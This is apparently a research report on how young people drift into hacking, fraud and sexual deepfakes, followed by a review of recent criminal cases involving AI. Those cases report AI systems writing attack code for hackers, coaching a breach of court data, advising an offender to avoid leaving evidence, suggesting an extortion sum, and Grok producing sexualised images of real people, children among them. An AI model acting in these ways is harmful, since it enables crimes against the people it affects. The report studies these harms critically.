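Few interviewees remember deciding to become criminals. One of Martineau's interviewees said, "I didn't wake up one day to be a hacker". Leukfeldt and Bekkers describe young people trying out what they have just learned, which blurs the line between legal and illegal. The National Crime Agency found that many of the young people who broke into networks wanted to get around school or parental controls, or used their school to test their skills.

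Martineau and colleagues found that most of their interviewees had no intention to hack when they started and formed one as the rewards came in. This is compatible with the survey by Aiken and colleagues, in which intention was the best predictor of hacking, because respondents who already hacked could have formed the intention after they started.

Distance from the victim makes the next step easier. One man in Martineau's study had blackmailed people online but could not imagine stealing from a shop. He said he saw each victim "as an object that I wanted money from". Others blamed companies for weak security. The researcher Matthijse also emphasizes the role of the digital setting in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Which road leads to cybercrime?*, which includes the remark that online crime "feels like a game".

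Young hackers tend to start making money from hacking late in their development. One interviewee hacked accounts for friends at no charge until a grateful customer insisted on paying. Another warned companies about flaws in their systems and, when they ignored him, began selling his access instead. A third turned to crime for income when he could not find a legal job. By this stage a hacker may be teaching or supplying others. Moneva (2023), in *Fieldwork experiences researching cybercriminals*, notes that some hackers in criminal groups carry out the technical work themselves, while others enable people who lack the knowledge to commit crimes.

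The debriefs give much the same picture. The press statement on the 2017 assessment, republished as *Young cyber criminals motivated by peer respect and accomplishment*, puts status and achievement ahead of money. One should discount this somewhat, since offenders talking to police have reason to cite curiosity and a love of challenges rather than greed. But some of Martineau's interviewees were frank about blackmail and fraud, so they were not simply trying to look good. Money also quite plausibly comes later, because a 12-year-old beginner has little to sell.

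The agency is less sure about what drives young people further than its wording can suggest. It judges it "likely" that belonging and praise are a key motive for escalating, but only a "realistic possibility" that interest in technology is the main driver. On its probability scale, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent and "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent. The agency also uses "realistic possibility" for two claims that are easy to mistake for findings: that the age of offending has fallen since 2017, and that most young offenders start between 13 and 17.

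### Status and recruitment in loose groups

Teenage hacking groups date back to the early decades of home computing, when, according to Lee and Holt, the "414 gang" and the "Masters of Deception" caused alarm by attacking prominent organisations. The best-known recent example is Scattered Spider. Krebs (2025) describes it in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* as a loosely affiliated, English-speaking group. Its members often pose as employees to trick a company's IT help desk into letting them in. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on Marks & Spencer, Harrods and the Co-op.

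Much of the skill here is persuasion, which gives fluent, confident English speakers an advantage whatever their programming ability. They can get into serious crime without spending years teaching themselves technical skills.

The Transport for London case offers the closest look at two members of Scattered Spider. In sentencing remarks that the Judiciary of England and Wales published in July 2026, the judge found that "selfish bravado" was their main motive. They broadcast their progress during the attack to a small audience of like-minded enthusiasts, and the younger, who had recently turned 17, recorded videos of it. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack* describes both as spending most of their time online in their bedrooms. Cryptocurrency worth millions of pounds passed through accounts they controlled, but neither spent it conspicuously. That fits a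 desire for status, although people the police are already watching have good reason not to flaunt money.

Status is unlikely to be the only motive for Scattered Spider's members. US prosecutors link them to 120 intrusions and at least $115 million in ransom payments (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). In November 2026, a US court jailed a 24-year-old Scottish member for six years over a scheme that stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*). A spectacular theft can reward the same person with both money and an audience.

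People seem to join such groups mostly through acquaintances. Computer Weekly describes the older Transport for London attacker as an associate of a key member of Lapsus$, a group led by teenagers. If people keep their contacts when they move between groups, a group's name may matter less than the circle of people who know and respect one another. In 2022, the National Crime Agency judged that exploitation by criminals was unlikely to be a major pathway into cybercrime for young people, though it did not rule it out.

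That judgement may be out of date. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026), written with the police, warns that types of offender are merging and that young Western cybercriminals are involved in violent extremism. The published summary gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell whether this is a trend or a few alarming cases. HackShield's *Children know where the line is when it comes to hacking* adds that the Dutch authorities see prestige and status, as well as financial gain, as motives in these networks.

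### How young people get into online fraud

Young people who commit fraud online mostly follow a different path from hackers. The table shows the contrast Bekkers draws in the interview with the Cyber Security Coalition.

| | Hackers | Online fraudsters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-control | Higher than usual | Low |
| Education | Often intelligent, with programming skills and training or work in IT | Poor results at school |
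| First motive | Challenge, with reputation or money later | Money |
| Companions | People they know from games or in person | People they grew up with |
| How they learn | Videos, forums and practice | From the group, and through social media |

Fraud networks usually begin in one neighbourhood. Bekkers describes a core of up to a dozen people who trust one another because they often grew up on the same street. They may use hundreds of money mules to move what they steal. Recruiters approach people in parks and homeless shelters and advertise on Telegram, Instagram and Snapchat. Even the online adverts may ask whether the reader lives in a particular province, because somebody has to withdraw the cash in person.

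A money mule needs only a bank account, and the reward is quick money. A hacker usually has to impress people before they take any interest. AI could therefore affect the two differently, because a chatbot can supply technical skill but not a bank account or a childhood friend.

The contrast is probably less clear among serious offenders. Moneva notes that criminal hackers rarely limit themselves to hacking, and Scattered Spider combines intrusion with impersonation, extortion and theft. Bekkers also reports that some online fraudsters had previously committed offline crimes for money, including one suspect whom police had arrested for robbery with a machete and a gun. Few of Martineau's interviewees had a comparable history. Seven had used illegal drugs, but only two admitted to other traditional crimes, such as arson or shoplifting, and none admitted to violence against other people.

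### What young hackers believe about getting caught

Young offenders generally expect to get away with hacking. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* reports that many of those in the 2017 assessment thought they were unlikely to be caught and saw hacking as victimless. In 2022 the National Crime Agency found that young offenders also believed the police did not care about minor computer crime or about people their age. The agency says this belief is wrong and probably a major reason they keep offending.

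The teenagers are probably right that they won't be caught for any single minor offence. Only about a quarter of the young hackers in Lee and Holt's data said that anyone, including the police, had found out the last time they hacked. But the risk grows with repetition. If police traced one attack in a hundred, a teenager who launched 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Getting away with the first ten may lead a teenager to underestimate the risk of continuing.

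Some booter users do not realise that they are breaking the law, partly because sellers advertise booters as legal tools for testing a network. The agency's 2022 assessment is inconsistent about how many, referring in different places to "some", "most" and "a minority" of those who use booters in gaming. The number matters for prevention because telling people the law could stop those who do not know it, but will do little to deter those who know it and expect not to be caught.

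A member of a hacking collective who sold attack tools told officers that a warning would have made him stop, according to Help Net Security. In the Transport for London case, a warning did not stop the younger attacker, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales. Police served him with a notice about hoax emergency calls in October 2023 and offered to help him move towards legal work, but he declined. At the time of the attack, he was on bail over ransomware attacks on US companies, and the older attacker was serving a youth rehabilitation order.

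Neither example shows how often warnings work. The first man was speaking to the police, with hindsight. The other two were on trial because nothing had stopped them, and teenagers who give up after a police visit never appear in a trial like theirs.

### Ways out

Most young hackers stop, as far as the police can tell. The National Crime Agency looked at 67 young people involved in denial-of-service attacks and found that eight (12 per cent) went on to more serious computer crime. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 22 per cent, and it would be higher if some progressed without getting caught. The agency says that most low-level offenders give up after contact with the police or when they leave the gaming circles that encouraged them.

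The former hackers whom Martineau and colleagues interviewed had stopped either because the justice system had caught up with them or because they had started to worry about their future and turned to legal uses of their skills. For *Hacker journeys*, Machande, Joinson and Smith (2025) interviewed seven former hackers about similar changes, including moves into penetration testing, where a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Interviews with former hackers can show how they stopped, but not how many others tried to.

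Not every young hacker can move into legal security work. One man in Martineau's study wanted to work in computer security but could not afford the training. Only three of the ten participants had gone on to college or university. A security employer may well ask for a qualification that a teenager who spent his school years online does not have.

Estimates of how many young hackers continue offending into adulthood are uncertain. Red Hot Cyber, a trade publication, cites a government analysis in which about 4 per cent carry on after 20. But Computable reports that half of the cybercrime suspects who appear in Dutch courts are over 25, so either a fair number persist or many people start as adults. The National Crime Agency describes some who start at work, when a job gives them the access and skills.

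### Who is missing from these accounts

The two sets of interviews cover 32 people, nearly half of whom Leukfeldt and Bekkers could include because the police had caught them. Those who get caught may be more careless or boastful than others. The larger gap is among teenagers who quit early. Someone who tried a booter twice and lost interest is unlikely to volunteer for an interview about criminal hacking, so the interviews probably make step-by-step escalation look more typical than it is. Leukfeldt and Bekkers call for larger quantitative studies to check the patterns they found.

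Police files have a different bias, because their contents depend on who makes the referrals. In the agency's sample of 188, almost everyone its own cybercrime unit identified had done something simple, such as paying for a booter. Schools and local police referred people for more skilled acts, such as breaking into a network.

The most quoted figure from these files is that the average suspect in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015 was 17, against 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the cybercrime average had been 24 a year earlier. Such a large drop in one year is much more likely to reflect a change in which cases the agency took on than a change in the age of hackers, and a single operation against a booter's customers could have been enough to cause it. The comparison with drugs is also a little unfair, since the agency pursues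 organised crime and local police would normally handle a 17-year-old with cannabis.

Finally, these are memories of growing up before AI tools were common. The agency's case files end in 2020. Martineau and colleagues finished interviewing in March 2024, but their oldest participant learned from electronic bulletin boards, the predecessors of web forums. A teenager starting today could ask a chatbot many of the questions these men used videos and forums to answer. Later stages would probably change less, because many of these men kept hacking for the reputation it earned them, which has to come from other people.

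## Criminal cases in which young people used AI

The best-documented cases of teenage hackers using AI come from Japan, where police arrested six teenagers in three investigations between February 2025 and July 2026. At least three of the six had started programming in primary school, before ChatGPT existed. AI seems to have made these boys faster, but there is little sign that it turned any of them from a beginner into a hacker. The clearest example of someone with almost no skill breaking into companies is a young man in Ethiopia, whose AI agents did nearly all the work.

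How much AI increased a suspect's ability to cause harm in each case depends on what the suspect could have done without it, so the increase may be small even where a chatbot wrote much of the code.

### Rakuten Mobile

The earliest of the three schemes began in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. According to The Japan Times (2025), police believe three boys, aged 14, 15 and 16 when arrested, logged in to other people's accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile and opened at least 2,500 phone lines in about six months. They sold the lines for cryptocurrency worth about ¥7.5 million, or roughly $20 a line, and spent it on online casinos and games consoles. The arrests covered only 105 of the lines. The boys admitted the allegations, and one said he had wanted to attract attention on social media with a sophisticated scheme.

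Accounts of the AI's role differ. According to an AFP report in VnExpress, *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), the boys developed their program with ChatGPT. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* (2025) reports that they used ChatGPT to make a home-made program more efficient. The 16-year-old led the development, but it is unclear how well he could program beforehand.

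The scheme also needed passwords and buyers, which ChatGPT did not supply. The boys bought the passwords from someone they met on the messaging app Telegram, and police found about 3.3 billion sets of login details on their computers. A program that fills in the same form repeatedly is fairly ordinary for a hobbyist to write. The scheme would probably have gone ahead without AI, though perhaps more slowly. If the 16-year-old could not program at all, he would have needed to find someone who could, which may not have been hard on Telegram.

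### Kaikatsu Club

In January 2025, attackers took about 7.25 million sets of membership details from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. Police arrested a 17-year-old over the attack that December (Jiji Press, *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator*, 2025). Police say he wrote the program with ChatGPT's help. He had won an award in a cybersecurity contest, and he told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. He announced the attack on social media beforehand and posted live updates there on its success. The company had to suspend parts of its app, but police found no misuse of the data.

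Police came across him in February 2025 while investigating another group of minors, and his boasting does not seem to have led them to him. They first arrested him in November, for allegedly buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card.

In July 2026, police arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old company employee who had been in high school during the attack and had once come third in a cybersecurity contest. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that he denies parts of the allegations. Police say he sent the server more than 7.24 million commands in three days, about 28 a second. A 19-year-old allegedly compiled the stolen details into a database.

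Nobody could send 28 commands a second by hand, so the attack needed a program, but it is not clear that the suspects needed ChatGPT to write it. Two of them had done well in security contests, and even if the first could not have written the program unaided, the second quite possibly could have. I think ChatGPT probably saved them hours or days, but police have not published the program or the chats that would settle the question.

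The program circulated in a group chat, and police believe that others may have taken part, including, most worryingly, a boy who was then in his last year of primary school. If he did, he was like a script kiddie, and it would have made no difference to him whether the older boy had written the program by hand or with a chatbot. AI could still indirectly draw in more children like him if skilled teenagers use it to make and share more tools.

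### Bandai Channel

On 4 November 2025, someone cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, in under four hours. Police arrested a 15-year-old boy in July 2026, and he admitted to the attack. Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026) reports that he had been programming since about the fourth year of primary school and found a flaw himself by studying the service's data traffic. The company blocked him, but he got back in about 30 times. It reported the attack to police the month it happened, and they traced him through communication records. Police had already arrested him in June 2026 over access to another person's account.

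He said he bore the company no grudge and did it because he could log in to many accounts. Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that he also enjoyed analysing network communications. The company closed the service for more than a month to repair its systems and refunded customers. Up to 1.37 million items of personal information may have leaked, but police found no sign of misuse.

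The headline of Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* refers to "ChatGPT-generated malware", but the boy gives a different account. In an Asahi Shimbun story republished as Hiru News' *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, he says he wrote the cancellation code himself, found it slow and used ChatGPT to complete it in another programming language. A boy proud of his programming might understate the help he had, but he also found the flaw on his own, which fits his account.

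If he is right, ChatGPT mainly added speed. If his first version had run at a tenth of the pace, it would still have cancelled about 4,700 accounts in the same time, which is a serious attack. The cost to the company might not have fallen by nearly as much, because it closed the service to repair its systems, and it would have had to repair the flaw however many accounts he had cancelled.

### Adults with and without training

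An adult case from South Korea shows much more clearly how much AI can speed up an attacker. In October 2026, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf clubs. *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026), on the news site ZDNet Korea, gives the fullest account. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, began in September 2025 with conventional tools for finding weaknesses in websites. At the end of August 2026 he started to rely on AI, combining a coding agent with a freely available system that runs test break-ins by itself.

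Police attribute 60 of the break-ins to the hacker's use of AI, and *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) dates them to a period of 44 days. That leaves about 30 for the year before, so his rate rose about sixteenfold, from roughly one break-in every 12 days to more than one a day. Some of the increase may have come from his year of practice and from being much less selective about targets, which probably made weak ones easier to find. But police were arresting his accomplices at the time, and it is hard to see how he could have hacked 60 organisations in six weeks without AI.

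He had spent three years at a security company carrying out mock attacks on its clients, and he learned hacking skills in that job, according to the Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Police nevertheless presented the case as evidence that AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime, and much of the coverage stressed that he had no formal training in computing. He had studied arts and sport, and he told investigators that he learned from YouTube and blogs. He is better described as a former professional without a degree in the subject, and his case is stronger evidence of how AI helps experienced attackers than of how it helps novices.

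The man in Ethiopia was much closer to a novice. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) summarises an investigation by OALABS Research, a group of security researchers. The man had taken over other people's servers and was running Claude, Anthropic's AI system, on them. One of the owners contacted the researchers, who could then read everything the man had typed. He gave vague, misspelled instructions, and Claude provided all the code. He took over several personal servers and reached data from at least 14 companies, but failed in his attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. The researchers identified him because he had asked the same agent to edit his CV.

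Spelling mistakes are poor evidence of inexperience, especially in someone who may not have been writing in his first language. Skilled programmers also give AI agents short, careless instructions. How little he contributed himself is stronger evidence. Without AI he could have bought attack tools, but he probably could not have chosen among them and adapted them to each company. This is the one case here in which most of the harm would probably not have happened without AI.

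Police in Australia allege that ChatGPT helped a Sydney man write code and gave him "coaching" in a breach of court data, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). If the allegation is true, the chatbot gave him the kind of help that many young hackers get from experienced friends they meet on forums.

### Whether age or inexperience matters more

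In these cases, youth and inexperience did not go together. The Bandai Channel suspect had been programming for about five years at the time of the attack, and the older Kaikatsu Club suspect for about eight. The Ethiopian man, whom Kashif describes as an adult, was probably older than some of them and seems to have had much less skill. An AI company would have missed him if it watched only for young users, and it would probably have missed the Japanese boys if it watched only for unskilled ones.

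Age may matter more for motive. The Kaikatsu Club and Bandai Channel suspects cited fun and opportunity, and one of the Rakuten Mobile boys wanted attention. The South Korean group wanted money. AI multiplied its break-ins but did not solve the problem of making victims pay. The group demanded ₩360 million (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and 박 reports that only one paid, sending ₩300,000 (less than $250).

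A teenager who hacks for fun or applause does not have that problem, because the break-in itself is the reward. AI that makes break-ins easier could therefore matter more to curious teenagers than to extortionists, at least until the teenagers want to make money. This is a guess based on a handful of cases, and the Rakuten Mobile boys only partly fit it because they sold what they obtained.

Police had arrested both Kaikatsu Club suspects over alleged fraud before arresting them over the attack. This fits Moneva's observation that criminal hackers rarely limit themselves to hacking.

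### Violence and other offline crimes

Cases of planned violence are harder to interpret, because violence rarely depends on technical skill. In August 2026, police in Massachusetts arrested a 17-year-old after a manhunt. In *17-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Plot Family Massacre in Massachusetts*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) states as fact that the teenager used ChatGPT to plan family murders, but no court had tested this allegation. Even if it is true, a teenager can plan such a crime without a chatbot. It matters more whether the conversations strengthened or weakened the intention, which cannot be determined from an arrest.

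In a Tokyo case, five teenagers allegedly beat a male student, broke his nose and asked ChatGPT how much money to demand from him. ChatGPT answered ¥150,000, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Set Extortion Amount in Violent Assault by Japanese Teens* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary. The teenagers would presumably have chosen an amount themselves without ChatGPT.

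A student in Missouri consulted ChatGPT only after he had damaged 17 vehicles, so the chatbot cannot have contributed to the damage. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026), citing a police transcript, reports that ChatGPT advised him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence. The conversation became part of the police file. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received probation.

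The Missouri student and the Ethiopian man both left a far more detailed written record of what they were doing than web searches would have. Offenders who confide in a chatbot may therefore be easier to identify and convict, which would offset some of the help they get from it. Running an open-weight model at home would keep the conversation away from an AI company, though police who seized the computer might still find it.

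### How firm the evidence is

Most public information about these cases comes from police statements made around the time of an arrest. For each case, the table shows the basis for the claim that AI was used and the last reported stage of the case.

| Case | Age | Basis for the claim about AI | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rakuten Mobile | 14, 15 and 16 | Police | Arrested; admitted the allegations |
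| Kaikatsu Club, first suspect | 17 | Police | Admitted the charges; juvenile court hearing under way in July 2026 |
| Kaikatsu Club, second suspect | 18 | Police, who say the attack used the first suspect's program | Arrested; denies parts of the allegations |
| Bandai Channel | 15 | Police and the boy's own statement | Arrested; admitted the allegations |
| South Korea | 32 | Police | In detention; case with prosecutors |
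| Ethiopia | "Young man" | His instructions to the AI agents | Identified by researchers |
| Sydney | Adult | Police | Charged |
| Massachusetts | 17 | Press report of an allegation | Arrested |
| Missouri | Student | Chat transcript in police records | Pleaded guilty; probation |

Only the Missouri case had led to a conviction, for damaging cars. In the three Japanese hacking cases, the courts may not need to decide what part ChatGPT played, since breaking into a server is illegal whoever wrote the program. If they do decide, the public may never learn the result, because Japan holds juvenile hearings in private.

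The chat logs are much better evidence than the police summaries. They show who suggested each step, where the user got stuck and whether the AI's code worked. The Kaikatsu Club chats, for example, could show whether the boy asked for a complete program or for help with a few lines.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

These cases don't show how many young offenders use AI or how much crime it causes. Police and journalists highlight the use of AI because it is new. ChatGPT came first in several headlines about the Japanese boys, although their offences were what they did to other people's accounts and servers. A teenager who did the same with a program from a forum might not have made the news outside Japan. All three hacking cases come from Japan, which may reflect what Tokyo police tell reporters more than how Japanese teenagers behave.

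An offender's use of AI is also weak evidence that the AI made a difference. Suppose that 70 per cent of teenagers who program use a chatbot to help them. About 70 per cent of the young hackers whom police arrest would then have used one too, even if chatbots had no effect on crime. As AI becomes a normal part of programming, nearly every hacking case will involve it, and its use will become even weaker evidence. Stronger evidence would be a higher rate of AI use among young hackers than among other young programmers of similar skill, or a rise in the number of offenders who could not program at all.

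Many victims never report attacks to the police. Only 15 of the roughly 90 South Korean victims had reported a break-in, and the investigation began because one of them complained. Even when a victim does report an attack, it may be unclear whether AI was involved. An expert quoted in ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か 識者「使われていない方が不自然」* (2026) says that outsiders cannot establish whether a particular attack used AI, although he thinks it would be unnatural if the recent wave of attacks in Japan had not.

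Failed attempts are even less visible. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot for an attack program, gets a refusal or a program that does not work, and gives up will not appear in any police file. If a thousand teenagers fail this way for every one who succeeds, looking only at the successes would make AI seem far more useful to beginners than it is. AI companies can see some of these failed attempts in their records. Their published misuse reports could help show how often beginners fail if they counted unsuccessful users as well as describing striking cases.

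Finally, the cases are out of date by the time they become public. The arrests came about 14 months after the Rakuten Mobile scheme began, 11 months after the Kaikatsu Club attack and eight months after the Bandai Channel attack. All three involved a chatbot that helped to write a program, and police did not describe an AI agent carrying out the attack in any of them. If teenagers began using agents in the way the South Korean suspect allegedly did in September 2026, many of the arrests would not come until well into 2027.

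## Sexual deepfakes made by school pupils

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show a real person nude or in a sexual situation. Making them is probably the kind of offence for which AI has most reduced the skill required. A pupil who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate needs only an ordinary photograph of her and an app, whereas the Japanese boys who used ChatGPT in their hacking still had to know how computers and websites work.

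People made fake sexual images long before AI. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey report by a US charity that fights child sexual abuse, describes the older methods as typically crude. A realistic result took time and expertise, because the maker had to fit a face to another body and match the light and skin by hand. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, told PBS News that people now don't need "any technical expertise whatsoever". Of the 24 young people who told Thorn they had made a deepfake nude, 70 per cent had downloaded the tool from their device's app store.

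AI tools also let one pupil make more pictures. Two boys at a private school in Pennsylvania admitted making about 350 images, according to Fortune (2026). If a convincing picture took an hour to edit by hand, 350 would have taken nearly nine weeks of full-time work, and few 14-year-olds would have done that much.

### How many pupils make them

Thorn has twice asked young Americans, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" Both times, 2 per cent said yes. The second survey, in Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), also found that 4 per cent of teenagers knew of a deepfake nude of themselves. Seven per cent had seen one of another minor, and another 13 per cent were not sure whether they had.

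Other surveys produced much higher figures. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of teenagers had made AI sexual content. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, reports that 55 per cent of respondents had used a "nudification" tool, which shows what a person might look like without clothes. Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2024), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, asked pupils what they had heard about at school and did not ask whether they had made anything.

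| Survey | Respondents (all in the US) | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 1,200 aged 13 to 20 | Making a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 aged 13 to 17 | Making a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media, late 2025 | 1,314 aged 13 to 17 | Making AI nudes or sexual content of anyone, real or fictional | 8% |
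| Steel, January 2025 | 557 aged 13 to 17 | Making an image with a nudification tool, including of themselves | 55% |
| Laird and colleagues, 2023–24 school year | High school pupils | Hearing of a sexual deepfake of someone linked to their school | 15% |

The gap between 2 and 8 per cent is mostly due to how the questions were worded. The same research firm, Burson, ran both surveys in overlapping weeks with similar online panels. But Common Sense Media's question also covered celebrities, fictional characters and the teenagers themselves. Among those who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51 per cent said some of it showed fictional characters, and 63 per cent said some showed themselves or people they knew.

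Steel's 55 per cent is much harder to believe. Of 9,098 parents who saw the consent form and the questions, only 967 let their child take part. If none of the other children had ever used such a tool, the 308 who said they had would be 3.4 per cent of the total. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result could depend on who agreed. Careless answers could also have inflated the figure, because four of the five possible answers counted as a yes. More than a quarter of the teenagers who started the survey gave an age outside the range for which the panel had selected them, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the data. The 55 per cent also refers to pictures that teenagers made of themselves, so even if it were correct, we would learn little from it about how many target classmates.

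Thorn's 2 per cent is the best available estimate of the share of teenagers who have made sexual deepfakes of other people. It is probably somewhat low, since some teenagers will not admit making them even anonymously. Even at 2 per cent, a school of 1,000 pupils would have about 20 who had made them.

The 15 per cent figure from Laird and colleagues is the share of pupils who had heard of a deepfake. Very few pupils could have made one, since a single picture in a group chat can reach a whole year group. About three-quarters of those who had heard of one said that a student had shared it. Quinn, in *Teens Now Fear Deepfakes More Than Real Nudes*, cites an even broader British figure of 13 per cent from the charity Internet Matters, which includes teenagers who came across a nude deepfake online or knew someone who had used a nudifying app.

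The surveys do not show clear growth. The share of teenagers who had been targeted went from 6 to 4 per cent between Thorn's two surveys, a difference that could easily be chance, and Common Sense Media cites a later figure of 12 per cent for the Center for Democracy and Technology's question. Over roughly the same period, reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to PBS News. Those reports cover images made by people of any age, and a few prolific adults could account for many of them.

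### Who makes them, and why

Most makers appear to be boys. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls had made AI sexual content, and the defendants in the Pennsylvania and Valladolid cases below were all male. Thorn's latest survey found the reverse, with 3 per cent of girls and 1 per cent of boys, but this is weak evidence because only about 13 respondents in total reported making any. Debby Herbenick, an Indiana University professor who advised Common Sense Media, says in its *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* that the higher rate among boys matches what researchers know about sexual harassment in schools.

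The only direct evidence on motives comes from the 24 respondents to Thorn's first survey who had made sexual deepfakes and gave their reasons in their own words. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge for bullying. A 15-year-old was curious to see what it would look like. One 18-year-old did it on a dare, and another gave sexual arousal as the reason. These answers show the range of motives but not which is most common. The group was also older than the pupils in a typical school case, and more of them had made images of adults (62 per cent) than of minors (36 per cent).

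About two-thirds of the makers had shared the pictures, most often with people at their school or with friends they knew only online, and roughly a quarter had shown them to the person depicted. This fits with making the pictures for jokes, status or humiliation, all of which need an audience. Another quarter or so had shown nobody. Their victims may never find out, which is one reason the number of teenagers who say someone has targeted them is likely to be too low.

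Young hackers win status through skill, but using an app that anyone can download doesn't earn a reputation for skill. A boy who wants attention from a deepfake therefore has to get it through his choice of victim. This is an inference, but it would help explain why so many of the known cases involve classmates.

In Thorn's first survey, 78 per cent of teenagers knew that it was illegal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor, while 20 per cent thought it was legal and 2 per cent said it depended. Thorn did not publish separate answers for the teenagers who had made such images. Since they are only about 2 per cent of teenagers, all or none of them could be among the 20 per cent who thought it was legal. Lessons about the law would help a lot if these teenagers think it is legal, but hardly at all if they already know it is illegal.

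Teenagers may also believe that something is illegal without believing that it does harm. Among those who had seen AI sexual content, 82 per cent told Common Sense Media that making such content of someone without permission should be illegal, yet 23 per cent agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

### What courts and schools did with the pupils

The first case to attract wide attention in Europe came from Almendralejo, a small town in south-west Spain, where parents reported in September 2023 that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating on WhatsApp. DailyAI's *Spanish court sentences 15 children for creating AI-generated explicit material* reports that a youth court found 15 pupils aged 13 to 15 guilty of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 of offences against moral integrity. They received a year's probation and had to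 attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. Spain's data protection agency later also imposed a fine, its first for AI-generated sexual content involving minors, according to the OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025).

The Pennsylvania case also ended in probation, in March 2026. The two boys, who were 14 at the time, had combined pictures of at least 59 girls, taken from yearbooks, social media and video chats, with images of nude adults. Fortune reports that more than 100 pupils and parents came to court, where dozens of victims described how the images had affected them.

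In October 2023, male pupils at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nudes of more than 30 girls. Only one boy received a temporary suspension, according to Common Sense Media, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys responsible. A Louisiana middle school expelled a victim of sexual deepfakes for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images. Prosecutors charged two boys only afterwards, according to Associated Press' *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025).

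Ten boys in Valladolid, Spain, went on trial in 2026 over fake nudes of their classmates (OECD, *Minors in Valladolid Tried for Using AI to Create and Share Non-Consensual*, 2026).

Westfield's leniency may be unusual among schools that identify the pupils responsible. K-12 Dive reports that 71 per cent of teachers in the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey said that pupils caught sharing sexual deepfakes at their school had been referred to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days. But only 34 per cent of the pupils whom Laird and colleagues surveyed thought that their school was good at catching those who share such images.

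Victims often don't report the deepfakes. In Thorn's first survey, 62 per cent of young people who had never been targeted expected to tell a parent if it happened, and 42 per cent expected to tell their school. Of the 82 who had been targeted, 34 per cent told a parent or another trusted relative and 23 per cent told their school. Cases that reach court are therefore likely to be those with many victims, where there is a greater chance that at least one will speak up.

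These outcomes don't show whether the punishment worked, because there was no comparison group. Most of the 15 pupils in Almendralejo would probably not have reoffended even without punishment, once the whole town had found out.

### The Grok episode

For a short time around the new year of 2026, Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did what nudification apps do. When users of the social network X asked it to, it altered photographs of real people, often to show them in underwear or swimwear. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) mentions a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok turned into a picture of her in a bikini.

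The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the resulting estimate of 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so random error alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

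The larger figure needs more caution. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the researchers counted any image of a person in revealing clothing, including swimwear. They did not check the original photographs, the users' requests or whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images were public jokes, and Musk reposted a picture of himself in a bikini.

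X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, but Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

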